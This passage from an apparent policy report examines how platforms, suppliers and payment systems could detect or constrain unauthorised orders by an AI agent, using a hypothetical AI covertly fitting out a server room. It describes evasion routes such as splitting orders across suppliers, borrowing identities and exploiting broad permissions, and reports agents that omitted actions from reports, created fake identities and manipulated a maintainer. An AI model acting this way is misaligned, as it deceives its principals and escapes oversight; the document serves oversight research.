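The rules also don't test whether an AI placed the order. None of them depends on how a posting arrived, and several of the worst jobs came through the ordinary website. An AI fitting out a server room would request movers and an electrician at normal rates, and no rule would flag either order.

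### A procedure for checking orders

A platform could do better by combining several kinds of evidence and leaving the final decision to a person. It could reasonably start with information it already has and read messages only when something else looks odd.

The first thing for a platform to check is whether an order came through its website, its programming interface or an AI tool. It can tell as long as its own servers record this and customers can't edit the record. Keeping the record costs almost nothing. It can show that an order was probably automated, but not who wanted it.

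The next check is to compare the order with the account's history. If a design agency has hired only illustrators for three years, a sudden request for an electrician at a rented unit is worth investigating. This check is less reliable when an agent uses its employer's account, because the agent inherits the employer's good record. Closing a site to new customers doesn't prevent this. Amazon Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026, according to its *Participation Agreement*, but an agent could still place orders through an existing customer's account.

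The history must also be accurate. On RentAHuman, 35 of the 37 postings marked "completed" had no filled places. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that customers were getting work without paying for it. One of the pair had followed an Instagram page for a posting and sent a screenshot as proof, but the customer never accepted the application or paid. Other customers may have closed jobs they no longer needed.

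Timing is most useful when the platform measures it for each account separately. Twenty orders placed half a minute apart are a good sign of software, as are detailed replies within seconds at any hour. An agent that needs five jobs done over a month leaves no such trace, so the platform shouldn't treat normal timing as proof that a person placed the order.

Links between orders may reveal more, since accounts can share a payment card, device, phone number or delivery address. Fiverr's *Our Community Standards* bans multiple accounts opened for purposes such as fraud or getting around a suspension, which gives the site a reason to look for them. The address is especially useful for physical work, because the racks have to be in one room however many accounts order the labor. But each platform sees only its own orders. If the AI finds movers on one site and phones a local electrician, neither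 the site nor the electrician will see the connection. Suppliers have the same problem when a customer splits an order between them.

The platform should examine the content only after that. Requests for secrecy or contact outside the site are worth checking. ConductAtlas' *Fiverr Terms of Service* (2026) quotes Fiverr's ban on payment and contact outside the platform. Eurofound's *Upwork rolls out AI agent and updates its global TOS* reports that Upwork, another large freelance site, strengthened its communication rules in September 2025.

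AI-written text is a poor sign of an AI customer, because human clients also use AI to write job descriptions. Upwork's own assistant, Uma, helps them do this, as Edgecliffe-Johnson reports in *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* (2026). The models tested in *Inverse Turing Bench* were better than people at recognising AI in conversations, but even a perfect detector of AI-written text would flag many people who had used Uma.

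A person should then review the orders that still look odd. LinkedIn's report for the second half of 2024 describes a similar arrangement for content on its site, in which software removes clear violations, human reviewers handle uncertain cases, and users can report whatever both have missed. For a suspicious work order, the reviewer's best option is to ask the account's owner, through a channel the agent can't answer, whether they approved it, because none of the earlier steps can test for approval directly.

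Anyone whose order the platform blocks needs a quick way to appeal. The platform should explain what looked wrong, have a different reviewer check the case, and hold the worker's booking in the meantime if possible. Appeals also help the platform measure its false-alarm rate, though they will miss customers who leave without appealing.

### The base-rate problem

The base rate is the share of all orders that are of the kind being sought. When it is very low, even an accurate test flags mostly innocent orders.

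Suppose a platform handles 1,000,000 orders, of which 100 are unauthorised AI orders. Its test catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The test will therefore flag 90 unauthorised AI orders and 9,999 other orders, so only about 1 in 112 flagged orders will be an unauthorised AI order.

| False-alarm rate | Real orders found | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
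|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raises the chance that a flag is correct to about 1 in 12. Catching all 100 targets without reducing false alarms would barely raise that chance. A platform that wants its reviewers to take flags seriously should therefore work mainly on reducing false alarms.

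If the 0.4 percent rate from the RentAHuman study held on this platform, there would be about 4,000 false alarms. At 2.2 percent, which the same data can't rule out, there would be 22,000.

How often a flag is correct depends on what the platform is looking for. If a third of orders are automated, as on RentAHuman in its first weeks, and a test catches 90 percent of automated postings with 1 percent false alarms, about 98 percent of the postings it flags will be automated. A company could truthfully advertise that figure even if its product were nearly useless for finding unauthorised orders.

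Reviewing 10,090 orders is affordable because, at ten minutes each, it would take about 1,700 hours, less than a year of full-time work for one person. Keeping reviewers attentive would be harder, because they would see more than a hundred legitimate orders for every unauthorised one and might start approving everything. If they recognised 80 percent of the unauthorised orders and wrongly blocked 2 percent of the legitimate ones, they would stop 72 unauthorised orders and block 200 legitimate ones. With the better test, they would still stop 72 but block only 20 legitimate orders.

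Combining tests can greatly reduce false alarms if their errors are independent. If 100 orders came from AIs and a million did not, two independent tests might each catch 90 percent of the AI orders and wrongly flag 1 percent of the others. Flagging only the orders that both tests pick out would catch 81 AI orders and wrongly flag 100 others. But signs such as rapid posting and repeated wording are seldom independent, because an ordinary firm's script produces both.

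A platform could also accept a strict test that misses most AI-originated orders. An AI fitting out the server room has to place at least five orders, and a test that catches only 30 percent of such orders would have an 83 percent chance of catching at least one of the five if its misses were independent. The real chance is probably lower, because the same agent writes all five orders and a style that gets one past the test may get the others past it too. The AI may also split its orders among several platforms, leaving each with fewer to catch. Even so, a strict test that rarely flags innocent customers seems better than a broad one that raises so many false alarms that nobody believes its flags.

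These inputs are assumptions. Nobody knows how common unauthorised AI orders are, and no one has published a set of confirmed cases that could be used to test the 90 percent detection rate. Platforms could measure their detection rate by letting researchers' agents place harmless test orders and counting how many their systems flag.

### What platforms let agents do

Upwork has quickly opened its site to AI agents. In March 2026 its chief executive, Hayden Brown, told Edgecliffe-Johnson that clients' agents were already posting job ads, though without much success so far. In April, ChatGPT could draft a job post, but the user had to leave the chat to publish it (The Letter Two, *You Can Now Use Upwork in ChatGPT to Find Freelancers*, 2026). By August, agents could publish posts from inside the chat.

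Upwork's terms for a limited trial of AI agents took effect on 30 June. *Change record* (2026), from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, describes three kinds of agent action. An agent could search and read without asking. It could draft a message, proposal or job post, which the user had to confirm. To sign a contract or move money, the user had to log in to Upwork and do it there. Any agent-written text that other users would see had to carry a label saying that an agent wrote it. A second ConductAtlas *Change record* (2026) adds that Upwork may flag or remove messages without the label.

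On 10 August, Upwork made its MCP server available to every client and freelancer (Upwork, 2026). The company said it did this partly because agents had already been trying to log in on their users' behalf. An official connection probably makes detection easier, because the platform can record which orders come from agents.

The exact limits depend on the AI tool. According to Upwork, Claude users must go to its website to fund a milestone or approve a payment, and ChatGPT users must also send the hiring offer from there.

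Taskrabbit, which specialises in local jobs such as furniture assembly, lets an AI do much less. Taskrabbit (2026) says Claude can check whether a service is available and provide a link, but the user then chooses and books the worker on Taskrabbit.

Airtasker, an Australian marketplace for similar work, went much further in August. *Airtasker launches ChatGPT booking for local services* (Tarre, 2026) reports that users can post a task, accept an offer and assign a worker without leaving ChatGPT, while Airtasker holds the payment. Other agents can connect through a public address. The service also operates in Britain and the United States. One of Airtasker's example requests is "Book the top-rated Tasker for my yard clean-up", which leaves the choice of worker to the software.

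It is less clear where a person must step in when Claude uses the Fiverr connector. Anthropic's Claude directory, *Connectors and plugins*, gives the connector's description as "Find and hire freelancers". Fiverr's chief executive, Micha Kaufman, expects AI agents to initiate some hiring decisions, according to PYMNTS's *Fiverr Says Humans Remain Essential as AI Influences Hiring*.

| Platform | What an agent can do | What the user must do |
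|---|---|---|
| TaskRabbit | Check availability and provide a link | Choose and book the worker |
| Upwork | Search, and post jobs or send messages once the user confirms | Fund and approve payments on the website |
| Airtasker | Post a task, accept an offer and assign a worker | Sign in and grant access |
| Fiverr | Find and hire freelancers, by the connector's description | Not stated in the directory |
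| RentAHuman | Post tasks, choose workers and manage payments | Supply a funded account |

RentAHuman was built for agents, and its *Hire humans for any task* invites customers to "let your AI agent make the match". Airtasker may matter more for an AI that needs physical work, because it is an established marketplace with nearly 40,000 active workers a month. Two-thirds of the tasks its customers arrange through the new service are hands-on jobs such as removals, trades and cleaning. The server room would need mostly that kind of labor.

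Rules that require a human to confirm payment also protect less than they appear to. A click on "confirm" shows only that someone or something with access to the account approved the payment. If an AI agent controls a browser where the user is already logged in, the platform may not be able to tell the agent's click from the user's. The protection therefore depends on how reliably the platform can check that a person gave the approval.

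### Declaration compared with detection

Upwork's label requires customers to declare when an AI is acting for them. When customers are honest, this takes less effort and is more accurate than detection, which relies on guessing from writing style or timing. It also lets workers know that an AI is involved, which they otherwise wouldn't know.

A customer's statement that they are human may be worthless if nobody checks it. In the February data from RentAHuman, the customer-type field read "human" on 300 of 303 postings. Mehta and Deshkumar say these included all 99 programmatic postings, but elsewhere they list an account with programmatic postings among the exceptions. The field apparently defaulted to "human". It would be safer for the platform to set the label itself whenever an order arrives through an agent connection, so that the label doesn't depend on the honesty of the user or the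 agent.

A misaligned agent that wants to hide would avoid the official connection, but declaration could still help to find it by ruling out honest agents. Suppose that 100,000 of the million orders are AI-originated, including the 100 unauthorised ones. Without declaration, a perfect detector of AI origin would flag all 100,000, and only one in 1,000 of those would be unauthorised. If customers declared 99 percent of the authorised AI orders, about 1,100 undeclared AI orders would remain, and one in 11 would be unauthorised.

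A realistic detector would lose most of this benefit, because it would also mistake some people for AI. With a 1 percent false-alarm rate, it would wrongly flag 9,000 of the 900,000 human orders, and fewer than one in 100 flagged orders would be unauthorised. With a 0.1 percent rate, about one in 21 would be. Declaration and detection work best together, but only if the detector very rarely mistakes people for AI.

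Declaration also doesn't help when an agent exceeds its instructions while using the official connection. The order would be correctly labelled, but the agent's owner might not know about it. Upwork's terms make the user responsible for everything the agent does, which gives the owner a reason to watch it. Notifying the owner of each new order would give them a chance to stop it. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest putting a similar check in the agent's software, which would ask a human before placing any high-risk order.

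### Privacy and legitimate users

Most orders that a detector wrongly flags belong to people with ordinary reasons for using software. A small business may post every job through a script. Someone writing in a second language may have an AI draft all their messages, and a person who finds typing difficult may have an agent do everything on the site for them. These customers would look suspicious far more often than others, so their false-alarm rate could be much higher than the overall rate.

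Platforms have faced a similar problem with scripts. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy* allows them within limits but leaves the company to make "tough calls" about unusual activity they cause. Other marketplaces are writing rules too, and Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* adds a policy on AI agents for its sellers. Published limits let legitimate users check in advance whether their software is allowed.

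False alarms also cost workers money. If the test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate delayed each flagged job by a day, about 10,000 legitimate jobs would start late for every million orders, and some workers would lose the booking. Customers may then move to a platform with fewer checks. Tarre reports that the typical task booked through Airtasker's ChatGPT service is worth 20 percent more than the marketplace average, so platforms also have a financial reason not to slow these orders.

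How much a platform intrudes on privacy depends heavily on which signal it uses. A record of how an order arrived reveals little about anyone. Linking accounts by device, card and address creates a record of who had work done in which building, and scanning messages exposes private details of workers as well as customers. A thief, an abusive employee or a government that wanted to know who had hired whom could misuse such records.

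Platforms can better protect customers' privacy by limiting the more intrusive checks to orders that already look unusual, and by deleting the links they find when a review clears the customer. Asking an account's owner to confirm an odd order needs very little new data and takes the owner about a minute. For most orders, that is probably a better use of the platform's effort than trying to tell whether a machine wrote the customer's messages.

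## Screening orders at suppliers and contract manufacturers

An AI might hire workers for the server room through freelance platforms, but it would get the servers from a supplier. Some suppliers have checked their customers for decades, mostly to keep dangerous goods from people who might misuse them.

### How a business order differs from a gig

A business order usually involves more information than a gig posting, which can be three lines long. It usually starts with a specification of exactly what the customer wants, such as the memory in a server or the tolerances of a metal part. The supplier replies with a quotation, often after asking questions, and the customer accepts it with a purchase order that gives billing and delivery addresses. The customer and supplier then stay in touch about delays, faults and the next order.

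Many suppliers ship goods first and expect payment 30 days later, so they run credit checks on new customers to learn how long a company has existed and whether it pays its debts. The purpose is to avoid losing money, so a supplier has much less reason to check a customer who pays in advance.

A supplier has more chances to notice something odd than a mover who spends one afternoon on the job, but it may be no better at spotting an AI. Most of the contact is by email, and language models write specifications well. Large companies have also used software to send orders automatically for decades, so a supplier that refused all automated orders would lose some of its best customers.

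### A supplier's checks in order

The most developed checks are in DNA synthesis, where companies make DNA to match a sequence the customer sends, and some sequences could help someone build a pathogen. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four sets of guidance issued in 2024 by the American and British governments, an industry consortium and the International Organization for Standardization. All four recommend checking every customer's identity, with closer checks for risky orders. The paper also describes forms that IBBIS, a nonprofit in Geneva, wrote to help apply these recommendations.

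A supplier first checks who the customer is. IBBIS's form collects a new customer's name, email address, phone number, shipping address, institution and website. Staff look up the name on government watchlists, confirm that the email address works and matches the institution, and find the shipping address on a map. These checks are unreliable because different people share names, most countries have no sanctions list of their own, and genuine researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal email accounts. DNA makers also haven't agreed on whether a working email address is enough for someone ordering harmless DNA.

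The supplier then checks what the item can do by using software to compare its sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. The software flags any "sequence of concern". Vaccine researchers need such sequences too, so a flag leads to closer checks rather than automatic refusal. Staff may hold a video call or ask for government identification, and they look for publications, grants or permits that show the customer does this kind of work.

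Judging whether the stated use fits is harder. Customers often write only "research purposes", and even a detailed answer may mean little to a reader who specialises in a different organism. IBBIS therefore lets suppliers rely on a signature from the customer's biosafety officer, who oversees the safe handling of biological material. Of these checks, this one comes closest to catching an unauthorised AI order, because a second person in the customer's organisation must confirm that the work is approved. But the check applies only to sequences of concern, and some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process.

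The supplier also has to know where the item will go. A reseller may order DNA for a laboratory that the manufacturer never hears about. In its form, IBBIS asks resellers to promise to screen their own customers, but this works only if they admit to being resellers. Carter and colleagues call this the least developed part of screening. They suggest that suppliers everywhere look more closely at customers who try to stay anonymous, want delivery to a home, or have a name on the United Nations sanctions list.

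If doubts remain, the supplier can refuse the order and may also report the customer. Refusal alone does little if the customer can try elsewhere. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), written by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, proposes that by 2030 more than 80 percent of suppliers should screen orders and 90 percent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 percent of suppliers screened orders and caught nine in ten dangerous ones, 72 percent of attempts at randomly chosen suppliers would fail, but a buyer who kept trying would eventually succeed. If each refusal also led to a report, and half of the reports stopped the buyer for good, the buyer's chance of ever succeeding would fall to about 44 percent.

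*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, November 2026) says that Sentinel Bio wants to develop ways to pass signs of misuse to law enforcement. If a customer merely seems odd, a supplier of servers or sheet metal has no obvious agency to report them to.

### How well DNA screening works

*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately two human experts and five AI models check customers. It paired each of 41 real researchers with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. The experts and models had to confirm each researcher's institution, its type and who owned the email domain, check for sanctions, and search for past work related to the order.

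The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to publication and sanctions databases, was right 90.2 percent of the time, compared with 89.0 percent for the experts. With four judgments for each of 41 customers, the difference is about two judgments. Screening with the model cost $1.18 per customer, including the time of a person who made the final decision, compared with $14.04 for the experts.

The test was small, and the person who determined the right answers knew which screener had given each response. Every profile described a real researcher, so the test also can't show whether either method would recognise an invented customer or an impostor, which matters more for finding an AI that pretends to be someone.

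Published evidence on whole orders is limited. IFP describes a 2025 study suggesting that many suppliers had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Critics disputed the study's methods, but IFP says several unpublished studies support the general finding. IFP's writers helped with one of those studies and reviewed two others. They also report that a supplier sent a short fragment of the Ebola genome to their shared office without asking any questions.

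According to IFP, a study in *Science* found that AI design tools from about 2023 could alter dangerous sequences enough for screening software to miss them. Developers have since patched the software. When researchers altered a few harmless proteins in a similar way, the proteins did not reliably keep working. Monrad and colleagues warn that, without further patches, AI agents may make many current screening protocols inadequate.

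The biggest gap may be suppliers that don't screen at all. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson et al., 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without announcing it, which IFP would prefer because a public list of suppliers that screen would also show criminals which ones to avoid.

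IFP compares this uncertainty to LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2 percent of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. But in IFP's model of DNA orders, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10 to 20 percent adds almost no benefit, and the benefit grows quickly only above 50 or 60 percent. Uncertainty would deter an AI only if the AI thought a failed order might expose it.

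### The rules in late 2026

On 5 November 2026, the United States issued a new policy on buying synthetic DNA. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences must buy the DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers, whereas the previous framework relied on their own statements of compliance. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

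The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill that would fill this gap by having the Secretary of Commerce require DNA makers to screen orders and customers. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a similar bill in the House.

RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* found that screening in Europe was largely voluntary and uneven. The EU's proposed Biotech Act might introduce customer checks in late 2026, but it was still a draft in July, according to Acelas and colleagues. Britain relies on 2024 guidance that, unlike that year's American framework, recommends government identification for buyers of sequences of concern. According to IFP, the British government has made mandatory screening a priority.

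American rules can also influence suppliers abroad. IFP spoke to a German DNA maker that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

### Warning signs in export control

Export controls restrict the sale of certain goods to particular countries, buyers or uses. They cover some precise machine tools, which can make parts for missiles and centrifuges, and many advanced chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security publishes a list of warning signs for exporters, including:

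- a customer with little business background, or one who won't say what the product is for;
- a product that doesn't fit the customer's line of business;
- an offer to pay cash for an expensive item that companies usually buy on credit;
- a customer who doesn't understand the product but wants it anyway;
- a refusal of routine installation, training or maintenance;
- a shipping agent named as the final destination.

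The bureau tells exporters to resolve such doubts before they ship, and not to avoid information that might stop a sale. Guidance from May 2025 added warning signs for advanced AI chips, such as a data center that can't show it has enough power and cooling to run them.

The list is meant to find hidden buyers, typically behind a front company. An AI acting without permission is also a hidden buyer, so some of the signs would fit it by accident. If it traded through a company formed last month, for example, the company would have no history. Other signs wouldn't fit, because the AI would probably understand the product very well, and in the server-room example it wants installation because it can't mount the servers itself.

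These checks also apply mainly to goods leaving the country. If a supplier sells ordinary servers to a company in the same country, the order may never reach the staff who know the list.

### Circuit boards, machined parts, laboratories and server space

A circuit-board maker receives files showing where the copper and the holes should go. Software checks whether the factory can make the board, and an engineer asks about anything that looks like a mistake. American manufacturers often ask whether the design is for military equipment, which has its own export rules. Otherwise, they have little need to know what the board will do. A machine shop making a bracket from a drawing also has little need to know what the bracket is for, though a machinist might recognise a gun part.

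IFP and its research partners found a similar problem when they looked at more than 200 other places to intervene against biological attacks. A DNA sequence can reveal that someone is ordering part of the smallpox virus, but an order for pipettes reveals almost nothing about the buyer's intentions. Orders for servers, cables and brackets also tend to reveal little.

Remotely operated laboratories do experiments for customers who never visit, so an AI that used one would not have to hire anyone to handle the samples. These laboratories already do AI-designed work, so they would have no reason to treat AI-written instructions as a warning sign. Ginkgo Bioworks, for example, has described an experiment in which GPT-5 directed its automated laboratory, which the company also rents out as a "cloud lab". According to Carter and colleagues, the 2024 American framework covered cloud laboratories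 and contract research companies as suppliers of DNA. Sentinel Bio is starting a program to secure these companies' services more broadly.

Some data centers rent space, electricity and network connections to customers who bring their own servers. Their operators want to know whether the customer will pay, how much power the equipment needs and who will enter the building. Visitors usually have to show identification, but staff can often install or restart equipment for a fee, so the customer may never need to visit. An AI that used such a data center instead of a rented unit would need fewer hired people, but the operator could cut off its power.

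| Supplier | What it mainly checks for | When an AI customer might stand out |
|---|---|---|
| DNA maker | Dangerous sequences and unsuitable buyers | When a flagged order leads to a call or a request for sign-off |
| Exporter of electronics or machine tools | Controlled goods, barred buyers and front companies | When the company has no history or its story doesn't fit |
| Circuit-board maker or machine shop | Designs it can't make, and military or weapon parts | Rarely |
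| Remotely operated laboratory | Unsafe or unworkable experiments, and payment | Rarely, since customers already use AI |
| Data center that houses customers' servers | Credit, power needs and visitors | When someone has to appear in person |

### Orders split among suppliers

Order splitting means dividing a purchase among several suppliers, so none of them sees the whole order. Customers often do this for ordinary reasons, such as price or stock. In DNA synthesis, it can also hide what someone is making, because each piece may look harmless on its own.

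IFP considers detecting a dangerous sequence ordered in pieces from different suppliers one of the hardest unsolved problems in DNA screening. Short pieces reveal less than whole genes, and up to five times as many manufacturers make them. Monrad and colleagues say that screening only gene-length orders is no longer adequate because of new methods for joining short pieces. Some groups have started work on a clearinghouse that would compare orders from different suppliers and warn them when the pieces fit together.

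A clearinghouse would need information that customers want to keep private, such as a drug developer's unpublished sequences. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) describes SecureDNA, which can compare an order with a database of hazards without revealing the sequence. The supplier's software cuts the sequence into short stretches and turns them into codes with the help of separate servers, which never receive the sequence. The system then compares the codes with those of known hazards and returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied".

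Screening DNA orders is also cheap. The developers estimated that $50,000 of central hardware could screen all the world's DNA synthesis orders for five years. A single order can be checked against a fixed list without being stored, but to detect an order split into several purchases, someone has to keep records of earlier purchases and link those made by the same buyer. Even in coded form, those records would be an attractive target for thieves.

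Suppliers also compete with one another, so a record of who buys what would help a rival win customers, and competition law limits what they can share. An independent body could hold the records and tell a supplier only that an order needs a closer look. Most suppliers would still need to join, and the checks cost money. Gammack, an executive of a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers who skip screening may win the orders that careful ones delay or refuse.

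A rule that applied to everyone would remove that advantage. Large companies might then use the cost of compliance to keep out small ones, but ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), an advocacy paper, argues that this is unlikely because the market has many competitors and cheap screening tools exist. That seems right for checking sequences, because free software can do it. Checking customers costs more. At $14.04, one check would cost 7 to 20 percent of the price of a typical gene order ($70 to $210), while the AI-assisted version would cost less than 2 percent.

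Shared records would be less useful for finding a misaligned AI's server room than for detecting split DNA orders. A DNA clearinghouse can test whether several pieces would form a known pathogen. Equipment suppliers that pooled their records could find servers, racks and cooling units going to one address, but many small companies buy the same things for ordinary server rooms, so at any realistic base rate nearly every match would be innocent.

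### A server order that passes every check

Suppose a software company with 200 employees lets an AI agent buy its equipment. Without anyone's approval, the agent decides to set up the server room and orders 40 ordinary servers for $200,000 from a supplier the company has used for four years.

| Supplier's check | What the supplier finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | A registered company with an established account | Pass |
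| Is the buyer barred? | No match on any sanctions list | Pass |
| Will it pay? | Four years of paid invoices | Pass |
| What can the item do? | General computing, with no controlled chips | Pass |
| Does the stated use fit? | "Extra computing capacity" for a software company | Pass |
| Where will it go? | A commercial unit in the same country | Pass, though the address is new |
| Is there a reason to refuse or report? | None | Ship |

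Everything the supplier found is true, so better databases or stricter document checks wouldn't change the result. As on a freelance platform, the supplier can't tell from the order whether anyone approved it.

Only the new address might lead to a query. An email to the usual contact might reach the agent, but a phone call to a manager would probably reveal the problem within minutes. Even if the call cost as much as the $14.04 customer check in Acelas and colleagues' test, it would add less than 0.01% to the price.

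The supplier has little incentive to phone the company to confirm an order, because it expects the company to pay for anything ordered through its account. The company has much more at stake, so it could ask its suppliers to phone a named manager before sending anything expensive to a new address. This would also protect the company against ordinary fraud.

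## Tying each order to an accountable person

A platform or supplier could require a named person or firm to answer for each order, instead of guessing whether an AI wrote it. The mover or the server supplier would then know whom to call, sue or report if something went wrong. Customers who use software honestly would not have to prove anything about how they write.

The person named on an order has to exist and has to know about it. An order doesn't meet these requirements if the name was copied from a stolen passport, or if a manager's agent buys servers without telling him, even though every document carries the manager's real name.

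### Where a payment meets an identity check

Banks already have a legal duty to check who their customers are, so payments, such as the $900 an agent might owe an electrician for work on a server room, are a natural place to start.

If the AI hires an electrician through a platform and pays by card, it uses a card that a bank issued after checking a person or company. The bank looks for signs of fraud and may send the cardholder a code to confirm the charge. The platform then pays the electrician through a payment firm that checked his identity when he joined.

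With a direct bank transfer, each bank has checked its own customer's identity. In Britain and the euro area, the sending bank also compares the name the payer enters for the electrician with the name on his account. This protects the payer against fraud, but the electrician doesn't learn from it who is paying him.

A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer promises to redeem it for ordinary money, usually a dollar. A person or a program can create a wallet to hold stablecoins without showing identification. Identity checks happen mainly at exchanges, where people swap tokens for money. If the agent earned or stole its tokens and never used an exchange, the payer's identity may never have been checked.

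| | Card through a platform | Bank transfer | Stablecoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checked the payer | The card's issuer | The sending bank | An exchange, if the payer used one |
| Who checked the electrician | The platform's payment firm | The receiving bank | An exchange, when he cashes out |
| Check at the moment of payment | Fraud check, sometimes a code | Fraud and sanctions checks, sometimes a name match | The wallet's digital signature |
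| Who can undo or freeze it | The card's issuer | The banks, with difficulty | The token's issuer, by freezing tokens |

These checks establish who owns an account but not who decided to hire the electrician. If a company gave its agent a card, the bank correctly identifies the company and approves the charge.

Some checks cover only the worker. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, an Iranian lawyer describes signing up to RentAHuman and learning during registration that paid tasks were not available in his country. The site's payments ran through ordinary cards and bank transfers. European tax rules require platforms to collect the names, addresses and tax numbers of people who sell personal services, but not of the customers who buy them.

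### Recording a person's permission

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 to record what a person has allowed an agent to buy. It uses "mandates", which are digitally signed records of the user's consent. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two types. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy the items in an order, and a payment mandate shows the firm holding the user's payment details that the agent may pay for them. PayPal describes three types.

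When the user is present, the process runs as follows:

1. The merchant signs the final order and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent passes the order to a "trusted surface", a screen that shows it to the user and collects their signature.
3. The firm holding the payment details checks the payment mandate and releases a payment credential.
4. The merchant checks that the checkout mandate matches the order it created, then takes payment.

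The trusted surface must run on ordinary fixed code rather than a language model, because AP2's designers treat the agent as a potential attacker. The mandate also contains a hash, a value calculated from the order that would no longer match if the agent later changed the order.

A user who won't be present for the purchase signs a set of limits in advance. The agent later signs the purchase with its own key, and the merchant and payment firm check that it falls within the limits. The specification recommends that the user's permission expire as soon as the task allows.

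If there is a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what each party agreed to. They are better evidence than an agent's own account, which can leave things out. OpenAI found that one agent's final report omitted its use of someone else's test Ethereum. Loris Degioanni, the founder of the security company Sysdig, argues in Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it* that oversight should rely on records the agent can't modify.

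AP2 has some gaps. It forbids an agent from using one permission to approve several purchases, but the rule as written binds the agent, so a payment firm would have to keep its own records to enforce it. The specification does not cover how one agent might pass its permission to another. A repair job differs from an ordinary checkout because the price may depend on what the electrician finds. A platform could act as the merchant and issue a fixed order, but an electrician the agent phoned directly would never see a mandate.

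The card networks have their own schemes to help merchants distinguish known agents from unknown bots. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, agents sign their requests to a merchant's website, and the merchant checks the signatures against a directory of approved agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them tokens that stand in for the card number and carry the cardholder's limits.

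Coinbase launched x402 in 2025 to let software pay for online services without opening an account. A server answers a request with a price, the agent sends a signed payment, usually in stablecoins, and the server delivers the service. The basic protocol needs only a wallet address and does not record a human's permission. Of these systems, x402 would best suit an AI without a human sponsor, though to hire an electrician, the AI would still need to find one who accepts stablecoins.

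### Agent identifiers and proof of personhood

Researchers have proposed identifiers that would work outside any one payment system. In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues suggested attaching an ID to each running copy of an AI system, so that people dealing with it could look up who was responsible for it and whether it had caused incidents before. In 2025 Tobin South and colleagues proposed extending website login standards so that an agent would carry credentials for itself and its user, and a signed record of what the user had delegated to it.

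An escaped AI would not carry an agent ID. Car number plates help the police partly because officers can stop a car without one. To stop an agent without an ID, the platform would first have to tell it apart from a human customer, which is the same detection problem as before.

Steven Adler and colleagues proposed personhood credentials in 2024. An issuer such as a government would give each person one credential after checking that they were real and didn't already have one. The holder could then prove to a website that they were a person without revealing who they were.

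If a platform allowed only one account per credential, an AI that wanted 50 accounts would need 50 people to lend it their credentials. But the privacy that makes the credential attractive also prevents the platform from learning whom to call about an order. The platform would need a separate way to identify the holder, perhaps by having a third party keep the holder's name and release it only if a court required it.

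### How the checks fail

An AI can borrow, buy or invent an identity. One laptop host in the North Korean scheme earned about $185 a month, and at that rate an AI could rent a person's name and address for $2,220 a year. According to Live Science, Britain's AI Security Institute found that agents took unsanctioned real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious cases, an agent created fake identities and tried to manipulate the person maintaining an open-source project into accepting its changes. Passing a bank's document check with an invented identity would be much harder.

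Even when an order is placed under a borrowed name, investigators can question the person who lent it, which could make lending less attractive. If better records raised the lender's chance of getting caught from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5, the fine needed to offset a $2,220 gain would fall from $222,000 to $11,100.

A company can place an order in its own name even if no person makes its decisions. In a 1986 thought experiment recounted in JURIST, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company that replaced its workers with machines, let computers make its decisions and bought back its own shares. He argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this and that outsiders would hardly notice.

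In practice, people have to register a company and open its bank account, and the bank will normally ask who owns it. Others may have more trouble finding out. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a federal requirement to report their owners, so a supplier's check may show little more than a valid registration.

Permission can also be too broad. Suppose a manager lets an agent order "building maintenance" for up to $4,000 per job. The five one-off jobs on the server room take 132 hours, which would cost $6,600 at $50 an hour. The largest job, power and cooling, would cost $3,600, so each job would fit within the limit. A total limit of $4,000 would stop the agent before it finished, and restricting work to the company's existing addresses would stop the first job. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limit, so a rule about addresses is possible, but the user still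 has to think of it.

The hardest case for these systems is a person who willingly helps the AI, because that person can give a real name and real consent. They may also mean no harm. The developer who gave the agent ColonistOne "creative autonomy" might well have approved most of its emails if it had asked. A manager who sees 100 approval requests a day may stop reading them, so a signature shows who accepted responsibility for an order but not whether they understood it.

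### Who answers for an AI's order

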